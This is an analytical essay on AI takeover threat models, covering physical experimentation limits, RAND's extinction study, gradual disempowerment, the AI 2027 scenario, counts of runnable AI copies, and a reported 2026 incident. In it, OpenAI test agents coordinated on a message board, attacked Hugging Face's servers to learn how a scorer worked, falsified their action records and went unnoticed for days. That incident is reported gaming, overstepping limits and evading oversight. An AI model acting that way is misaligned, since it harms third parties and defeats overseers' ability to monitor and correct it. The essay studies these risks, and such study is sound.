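We can work out how much this matters. Suppose a share s of a project's time goes on building and testing, and AI does everything else k times faster. Then the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

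1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If a rocket takes ten years to develop, including four years of building and testing, then s is 0.4. With k at 100, the project goes about 2.5 times faster and takes just over four years. Making the AI a million times faster would hardly shorten it further, because the four years of building and testing would remain.

One of Lee's readers objects that physical tests are only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Engineers get a skyscraper right the first time by calculating what will happen, not by building one after another until one stays up. Lee replies that nobody will ever simulate a rocket launch atom by atom, so any simulation has to simplify, and only comparing it with a real launch can show whether it simplified correctly. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specifications, so the real rocket might blow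 up even though the simulated one worked. The reader answers that AI could learn from the records of past tests and could still run some of its own, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to outmaneuver people.

I think the skyscraper example supports both sides. Engineers can skip the prototype because people have been testing steel and concrete for well over a century. An AI system using familiar technology would benefit from earlier work like this, while one inventing a new kind of weapon would have far fewer results to go on. The need for experiments is therefore a bigger problem for stories in which a superintelligence invents something extraordinary than for Karnofsky's, in which AI systems could win with existing technology.

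The number of tests isn't fixed. If better designs halved the time for building and testing, the rocket would take about two years instead of four. Running tests in parallel could save more time, but only when one test doesn't depend on the result of another. Ten rocket launches cost about ten times as much as one, and they are harder to hide.

There are also things that no amount of thinking can reveal. *The Power of Intelligence* considers a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, since any limit on such a mind would apply to every lesser one. Its ability to predict would probably be limited. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, extending the forecast by just 20 days would require somebody to measure the starting conditions about 1,000 times more precisely, because the error would double ten more times.

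A lot of scientific work remains manual. Manufacturers have automated only a few hundred of the estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument, according to Nautilus. An automated centrifuge costs $80,000, compared with $2,000 for an ordinary one. An AI system could still do research by sending instructions to human technicians, but its experiments would go only as fast as the technicians could work. The company Medra hopes to avoid this limit by having general-purpose robots use the cheap instruments.

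The need for physical experiments doesn't slow AI down much when it is working on software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that researchers can test a better automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, while testing a better robotics researcher takes expensive trials in the real world. Hacking is mostly software work too. An attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target's software and often learn within seconds whether the attack works. So AI systems might become extremely good at hacking while they were still mediocre at making physical things. The need for experiments is a reason to worry less about exotic weapons, but it gives little reason to worry less about cyberattacks on the power grid.

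Lee adds that a lot of useful knowledge isn't written down. It is scattered in small pieces across a company or an industry, and some of it is in the habits of workers who couldn't put it into words. An AI system could ask them, but he doubts it would learn much faster than a person would. If a stranger started asking employees oddly specific questions, their company would probably tell them to stop answering. A reader points out that large organizations fall for fake emails all the time. An AI system that already worked for the company also wouldn't be a stranger, although it still couldn't collect what the workers can't explain.

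### Outliving the people who maintain it

An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the people who repair its power lines. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee says that AI may never be able to do without human workers, while Cotra says that it nearly can. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) also treats this dependence as important.

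Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they examined three ways it might do so.

The first was nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but the team thinks some people would probably survive even if AI launched them all. The warheads couldn't directly hit everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

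The team took engineered disease more seriously. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who ran its power stations had died. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but didn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

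The last scenario was deliberate global heating. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, and Vermeer says that a few hundred million tons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer and his coauthors accept that this is a true extinction threat and might disprove their hypothesis, but they find it unclear how AI would help cause it. A few hundred million tons is less than the world's yearly output of plastic, but it would be hard to make that much gas without international monitors noticing.

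The authors conclude that AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

They think AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not completely impossible, for AI to cause extinction. He thinks someone could plausibly build AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

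AI wouldn't need a body to run a chemical plant, since it could control the plant through its computers and get people to do the manual work.

The list of four requirements is useful for finding places to stop an attack, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. If a future AI system had an independent 30% chance of meeting each requirement, it would have a less than 1% chance of meeting all four. But the requirements aren't independent, since a system skilled enough to take over chemical plants would probably also be good at hiding what it was doing. If any system that met one requirement also met the other three, the chance of meeting all four would be 30%.

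The study also leaves out an easier way to cause extinction, which is to take control first. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone, because people tend to surrender once they think resistance is hopeless. The Netherlands had about 9 million people in 1940, and it surrendered after German bombers killed roughly a thousand of them in Rotterdam. An AI system that had taken control could make people keep running the power stations while it took its time building machines to replace them. It wouldn't need to survive without people until the very end, and it might never need to if its only goal was to stay in control.

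This is a good objection to using the study as evidence against takeover, but it doesn't show that takeover would be easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had been fighting them for days. An AI system would need an equally convincing threat, which again raises Lee's question about where it would get its army.

Extinction is also much harder to cause than the end of civilization. The team chose to study only the death of every human being, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Vermeer himself says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic. By the study's standard, a disease that killed all but 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people would not count as causing extinction, even though civilization would be in ruins.

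## The case that the danger depends on how much people hand over

Lee's trillion-dollar AI system has to hide its robot factory from the government, but it wouldn't have to if the government had ordered the robots. People who hold the third position, the handover view, agree with Lee that software with no access to machines is weak. But they expect companies and armies to connect AI to machines because doing so makes money or wins wars, so AI systems could gain physical power without stealing it.

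Suppose an AI system plans a warehouse company's deliveries and a manager approves each plan. After she rejects almost none of them for a year, the company lets the system send orders without her approval. The company later replaces most of its packers with robots, which the system also directs. The system may be no more capable than before, but its errors now affect what the robots do.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

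Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an early statement of the handover view, describes two ways a world that already uses AI widely could go wrong. He doesn't think the most likely catastrophe is a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

One danger is that AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets, which aren't always what people want. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than the crimes it prevented. AI systems told to reduce the count might find that discouraging victims from complaining works better than catching burglars. People would notice some of these tricks and choose better targets. But Christiano expects society to become so complicated that people would need AI to find the tricks, and that AI would be pursuing measurable targets too. People might get richer for years while losing the ability to steer society, and they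 might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

The other scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, so training might not remove it. While people can still replace such a system, it makes itself useful and looks harmless. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then start a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continuing to behave. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and that the forces they send to restore control ignore orders too.

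Christiano says that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. But his example of a police force that hides crime depends only on a badly chosen target, so that part of his argument could be right even if no AI system ever sought influence.

### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and policed the streets, a government would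 have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and citizens would find it harder to make the government listen.

The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison supports a weaker claim than the paper's argument requires. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. And oil states still need human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

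Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing their say in how society works. In a more extreme scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could plausibly lead to human extinction.

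This argument doesn't require Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems can coordinate in secret. But the result may not count as a takeover, because a takeover has to be against humanity's will. Giving up control one step at a time arguably wouldn't be a takeover if people were happy with the result, but it would be one if they later wanted control back and couldn't get it.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because people might keep a lot of power until AI had replaced nearly all of them. For example, a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a country's planes by going on strike, as long as nobody else can do their jobs.

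### Why extinction would need robots

The RAND team concluded that AI couldn't cause extinction unless it could keep running without human maintainers. Nanotechnology might replace those maintainers with microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. A superintelligent AI system might develop these quickly and in secret. Many people doubt that such machines are possible, but enough ordinary robots could do the same maintenance.

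An AI system could first gain influence over a government, perhaps as a trusted adviser to its leaders. It would then have people build robots, power stations and chip factories until these could maintain and replace one another. It would attack only after that, using existing kinds of weapons, because if it attacked earlier, it would soon lose its electricity supply.

The robots are the hardest part, because a network of machines big enough to replace the economy would be too big to hide, and other countries might bomb it before it was finished. But people have little reason to bomb robots that make cars and maintain data centers. They would probably invest in such robots and sell their factories any parts the robots couldn't yet make.

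People would still be watching, so the AI system might have to deceive them. Stuxnet, a computer worm, did this on a small scale when it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while operators' screens showed normal readings. But faking the readings for an entire economy is much harder than for one plant, because satellites, journalists and foreign intelligence agencies would all provide a check on them.

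### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The most detailed version of this story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. By the end of 2027, the scenario's fictional American AI system, Agent-5, could attempt a coup. But people could probably still shut Agent-5 down, so it waits and makes itself useful.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives red tape. Workers come for the high pay and build factories by following instructions on their phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

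In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, which secretly serves those systems' goals instead of people's. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and drones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a coauthor of the scenario, hostile AI could act as early as 2030 because by then it would have used robots to automate enough of the economy to survive without us.

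We can check roughly how many robots that would be. The scenario's authors estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster if it could trade with the human economy. If robot production starts at 12 million a year and doubles every year, the number of robots built in t years is:

(12 million ÷ ln 2) × (2^t − 1)

Factories would build about 32 million robots in the year and a half from the end of 2028 to mid-2030, or about 61 million if production doubled every six months. Karnofsky puts the number of working-age people at 5 billion, so there would be one new robot for every 80 to 160 of them. That might be enough, because robots could work day and night and nobody would need to teach children or cut hair any more. But the robots would have to be extremely versatile and reliable.

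Their speed of production is also doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that skeptics expect factory construction times and regulations to slow automation. A government can waive regulations for a special zone, but building the factories and installing the machines would still take time. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that AI agents had recently improved at coding faster than it expected. That makes the scenario's software more believable, but it is weak evidence about how quickly anyone could build the factories.

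### Cotra's AI production supremacy

Cotra asks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it. In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero. She defines three milestones, which we can illustrate with an imaginary factory that makes 1,000 chips a day:

- **Adequacy:** the machines can make something without people, even if it's only ten chips a day.
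- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would. For example, the factory might make 600 chips a day without people and 300 without AI.
- **Supremacy:** the factory would make more than 1,000 chips a day without people, because they only get in the way.

Chess has already reached supremacy. A person helping a chess program can do no better than accept all of its moves.

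AI production supremacy means reaching the third milestone across everything needed to make and run AI, including power plants, chip factories and the equipment in them. Cotra thinks AI would need such a wide range of physical skills to get there that people would also be useless for almost any other physical goal, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. By then, she writes, every country would depend completely on armed forces that run without people, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they chose to.

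But a country could keep human soldiers even if they made its army weaker, just as people still play chess without computers. Cotra's milestone is about what machines could do without us, and we might not let them do it. So her conclusion that every military would be automated holds only if keeping human soldiers would be too dangerous for a country, presumably because its rivals had stopped using them.

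Her forecast also depends on software skills leading to physical ones. She expects AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn to operate robots and factories from far less data than today's systems need. Lee's argument about learning by trial is a reason to doubt that this would happen quickly.

### How the three positions differ

Karnofsky's scenario where people use AI everywhere is close to the handover view, but he puts more weight on the number of copies. On the handover view, what the copies control matters more. Ten thousand copies that run a country's drones could be more dangerous than 300 million that answer customers' questions. AI systems also might not need a secret headquarters, since people would already be guarding and supplying the buildings where the systems ran.

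Lee and Cotra disagree about whether companies will stop needing people. In their discussion, Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because a simple machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot. Cotra replies that the chipmaker TSMC already can't keep up with demand from AI companies, so automating its workers' tasks would be very profitable if it allowed faster expansion. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable but isn't sure automation would help much, since he thinks most of the routine work is probably automated already. If Lee is right, people could still stop production by refusing to do the rest of the work.

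If the handover view is correct, the first signs will probably look like ordinary business news. Companies will let AI systems spend money without approval, chip factories will need fewer workers, and governments will relax rules for automated plants. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends unsupervised. Wages could be a misleading sign, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

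Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots and how much they cost to buy and repair. He says a rapid increase in their number would be a sign that he's wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Christiano expects occasional failures, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to address the larger risk.

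### Whether people would stop

The strongest objection is that people don't have to hand anything over. They can keep manual controls, stop using AI systems after an accident, and divide important work among rival systems so that none controls everything.

People have already set some limits. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and the US wrote this into law a few weeks later, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that funded earlier talks between the US and China. Institutions also change slowly. The policy researcher Andrea Castagna says in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that nobody can just put a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades.

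*AI 2027* has a second ending in which people slow down. The AI company's oversight committee votes 6–4 to reassess, and staff lock the shared memory that half a million copies use to communicate. The copies then have to write to one another in English, which lets weaker AI models read the messages and helps researchers catch the copies lying.

The usual reply is that anyone who stops loses out to competitors. Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of companies that insist on close human oversight. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US refuses because it's winning. Dividing power between rivals doesn't help in the story either, because the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal. The story shows how the objection could fail,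 but it isn't evidence that it would.

Competition is a problem when the owner of an AI system doesn't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose that removing a human check saves a company $10 million a year but adds a 1% annual chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so the company removes the check. If the accident would also do $5 billion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $50 million a year, but the company has no financial reason to keep the check.

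Governments can solve this problem by making companies pay for the damage or by requiring all of them to keep the check. US airlines, for example, must have two pilots in the cockpit, although autopilots do much of the flying. The second pilot is expensive, but no airline loses business to a domestic rival by employing one, because the rival has to employ one too.

It's harder to make such a rule for armies. No authority stands above the US and China, and even if an inspector confirmed that a drone waits for human approval, its software could be changed the next day. It's probably easiest to keep people in control of nuclear launches, since a mistaken launch would be catastrophic and a submarine that can survive a first strike doesn't have to fire back at once. Waiting for a person to decide is much riskier for an air-defense crew that has only seconds to shoot down a missile.

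## How many AI copies could run, and whether they could act together

Karnofsky got 300 million copies by dividing 10^30 FLOP of training compute by a running cost of 10^14 FLOP per second. Today's models take far less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI brought out in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If we keep Karnofsky's running cost, the same division gives:

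5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 5 × 10^12 seconds

That is enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. The figure is lower than Karnofsky's only because the training compute is 2,000 times smaller than he assumed. Newer models probably took more compute to train than Grok 4, but even ten times as much would be enough for only 1.6 million copies.

Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run one copy is probably too high for today's models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would use 5 to 30 trillion operations a second, which is 3 to 20 times less than Karnofsky allowed. At that rate, the compute used to train Grok 4 could run 500,000 to 3 million copies of a model like GPT-5 for a year.

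These figures are still low because they are based only on the amount of compute the developer used for training. About 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 16 million H100s, or 400 times as many.

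### What the world's chips could run

Each running copy keeps its working record in a chip's fast memory, so a chip can run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. Epoch AI has therefore based a newer estimate on memory supply and on tests of how fast chips run models. According to the summary in its *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models.

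A cruder calculation from the number of chips gives a similar result. In late 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that the models produced 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough for 4.4 million copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. If all 16 million H100 equivalents in the world ran the same models as efficiently, they could run nearly 150 million copies.

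So the hardware could run a population within about a factor of ten of Karnofsky's 300 million copies, but his copies all belonged to one developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they needed much of it for training. To run 150 million copies for a single purpose, AI systems would have to control nearly every AI chip on Earth, including those owned by rival companies and governments.

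The number of AI copies the world could run is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the number of copies kept growing at that rate after 2027, it would pass 300 million between late 2028 and the first half of 2030. Cheaper models could bring that date forward. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same budget buys many more copies of the same quality. Developers might instead spend the savings on more capable models that cost more to run.

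### Copies, human equivalents and useful workers

Suppose one copy produces 50 tokens a second around the clock, or about 4.3 million a day. Epoch AI uses two methods to convert tokens into people. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the copy produces as many tokens as 18 people. The second uses software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, the copy does the work of between half a person and five people.

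Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. A third method, which divides OpenAI's compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000. With estimates this far apart, we know little about whether the AI population at one company is closer to a city's or a continent's.

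Speed can also make the number of copies misleading. The 2025 *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That is roughly the size and speed of Amodei's "country of geniuses".

Running that many copies would also be expensive. At 2025 prices, GPT-5 cost about $1 to $10 for a task that takes a person an hour. At those prices, doing the work of 300 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would cost between $600 billion and $6 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Prices are falling fast enough that cost may not be an obstacle for long.

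Human equivalents are also not necessarily useful workers, because the conversion applies only to tasks the model can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and four other models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. If a model can't do a job, a million copies usually can't either, unless some succeed by luck and someone can tell which ones.

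Karnofsky's scenario relies on the copies' research, and even capable researchers can duplicate one another's work. A second identical car factory doubles the number of cars made, but a second identical research team might repeat the first team's discoveries. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that doubling the inputs to research therefore needn't double the rate of progress.

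Companies have reported running far fewer agents than the hardware allows. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July for a set of cybersecurity tests, and about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

### The Hugging Face incident

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had left off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw was not exploitable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

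The agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software. During training runs in May, some began leaving notes for one another on it. Heavy activity by agents knocked the service out on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The leaders handling the outage didn't realize how much the agents had been communicating. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board.

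Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the attack, which began on 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

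Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents don't seem to have wanted money or power either. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag that an agent hadn't obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

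The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

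OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after another alert, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

This is evidence that a large group of agents can work together for days without their owner noticing. It is weaker evidence that they could do so if their owner were looking for them. OpenAI normally uses other AI models to monitor the reasoning that its agents write before they act, but it wasn't doing so for these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

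The incident is also compatible with METR's assessment from earlier in 2026. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it thought they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

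### How well the agents worked together

The agents organized themselves better than a crowd of strangers probably would have. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Other agents divided their assignments into smaller jobs and passed them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed a shared vocabulary, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another.

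Some agents sought out others that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but produce information for everyone else. Human conspiracies have trouble finding volunteers for such sacrifices because the volunteers may go to prison. An agent whose run is about to end has less to lose, and others can use what it leaves on the board. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

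But the group also shared a mistake. Agents that read the paper describing ExploitGym wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag, and they warned others on the board. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. A group of 1,200 people with different backgrounds might have questioned the assumption sooner. Copies already share blind spots, and a message board can also spread an error to agents that might otherwise have avoided it.

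The agents also got in one another's way. In one message OpenAI quotes, an agent complains that another group's programs are blocking its work and that the group has ignored requests to pause. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. This suggests that the agents depended heavily on a few members, although activity may also have fallen because they had found little of use at Hugging Face. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general method of fooling the scorer.

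The agents trusted one another too easily. One stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on. Such trust helps a group act quickly, but a security team that found the board could have exploited that trust by posting an order to stop.

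Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Some agents refused, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. It was a security alert, not the refusals, that led OpenAI to its own agents.

### Whether agents would unite against people

Karnofsky's fourth step requires copies to coordinate to overthrow humanity, whereas the agents in July coordinated to cheat on a test. Those with impossible tasks would all have benefited from the same trick, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. Copies that work for different companies on unrelated tasks usually don't share such a reason.

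But agents also helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and OpenAI says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for the collective instead. In July, agents easily drew many others away from their assignments. This weakens the lawsuit example, which assumes that each copy stays loyal to its own client.

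The internal research model that drove the attack also worked with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both came from OpenAI, so we can learn little from the incident about whether American and Chinese systems, or even systems from two American companies, would cooperate.

The inclination to cooperate may come from training. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes this led to the unauthorized communication. It found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. If OpenAI is right, developers could probably train agents to be warier of one another, which OpenAI says it is now trying to do.

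OpenAI also found that safeguards can make a large difference. In the ExploitGym tests, a model could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when given the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. But even a low rate of misbehavior can matter when many agents are running. Suppose safeguards reduce the share of agents that misbehave from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. There would still be about three misbehaving agents among 30,000 at one company, and about 10,000 among 100 million worldwide. Those 10,000 might not be able to find one another, which would be much harder for them than for agents that shared one company's software service.

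A plot against people would also need much better secrecy. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, which is largely how the investigators found out what they were doing. Agents plotting against their owner would have to keep the plan out of that reasoning or make sure nobody read it.

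The agents also needed OpenAI's servers, regardless of what they did to other companies' systems. Researchers have tested in controlled settings whether agents can copy themselves to other machines, and some agents have completed at least parts of the process. But a copy that leaves its owner's servers can no longer easily communicate with the copies still there.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. The incident should change opinions about whether agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to, but much less about whether they would do so against humanity. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much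 of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What would settle the question

AI companies could publish how many agents they run at once and how many hours of human work those agents complete successfully without help. The second figure would be more informative than any estimate based on tokens or chips. If the hours completed grew much more slowly than the number of agents, most of the extra agents would be duplicating work or failing at it.

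To study coordination, researchers could repeat the July conditions in a sealed network and change one thing at a time, such as turning the usual safeguards on, giving the agents conflicting goals, or mixing models from rival companies. They could also add a few agents instructed to report any plot, and measure how large a group could get before one of these informers learned enough to expose it. If agents from rival companies joined as readily as OpenAI's did, the balance of power would look like a weak defense. But a secret alliance of 300 million would look far less plausible if a few informers could reliably expose a group of a thousand.

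The most important experiment would give the agents a goal that plainly harmed people and did nothing for their assigned tasks. If large numbers of them pursued it together, that would be strong evidence for Karnofsky's fourth step. If they refused, the result would be harder to interpret, because some of them might have realized they were being tested.

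## Earning money, stealing it and disrupting financial systems

The AI copies Karnofsky describes need money to rent servers or pay helpers. Customers already pay for the work that copies do, but AI companies keep the money. A population of AIs trying to get away from its owners would need its own income to cover its running costs. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, a full-time worker's output would have cost $2,000 to $20,000 a year, which an AI could easily afford if it earned an ordinary salary.

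### Freelance work

To find out whether AI can do paid remote work, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, animated advertisements, jewelry designs and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and all 240 together cost $143,991.

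An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer got. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

The scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about twice the next best model's score, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase probably comes from a better setup. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticize its drafts.

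Fable 5 might roughly break even on these projects. The average project was worth about $600. If the agent attempted all of them and clients paid the professional's price for the 15.8% that passed, it would earn about $95 per attempt. That's less than the $150 it was allowed to spend on each, although it didn't reach the limit on most projects.

An agent could do much better by taking only the work it's good at. Early agents did best at sound effects, logos, report writing and finding data. But current agents are poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human evaluators' verdicts on older models' work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. An agent that sent clients work like that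 would soon get bad reviews.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, which is a large part of freelancing. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. But the index also leaves out back-end programming, because it's hard to judge on the evaluators' website. AI is unusually good at programming, so the index may understate how much agents could earn.

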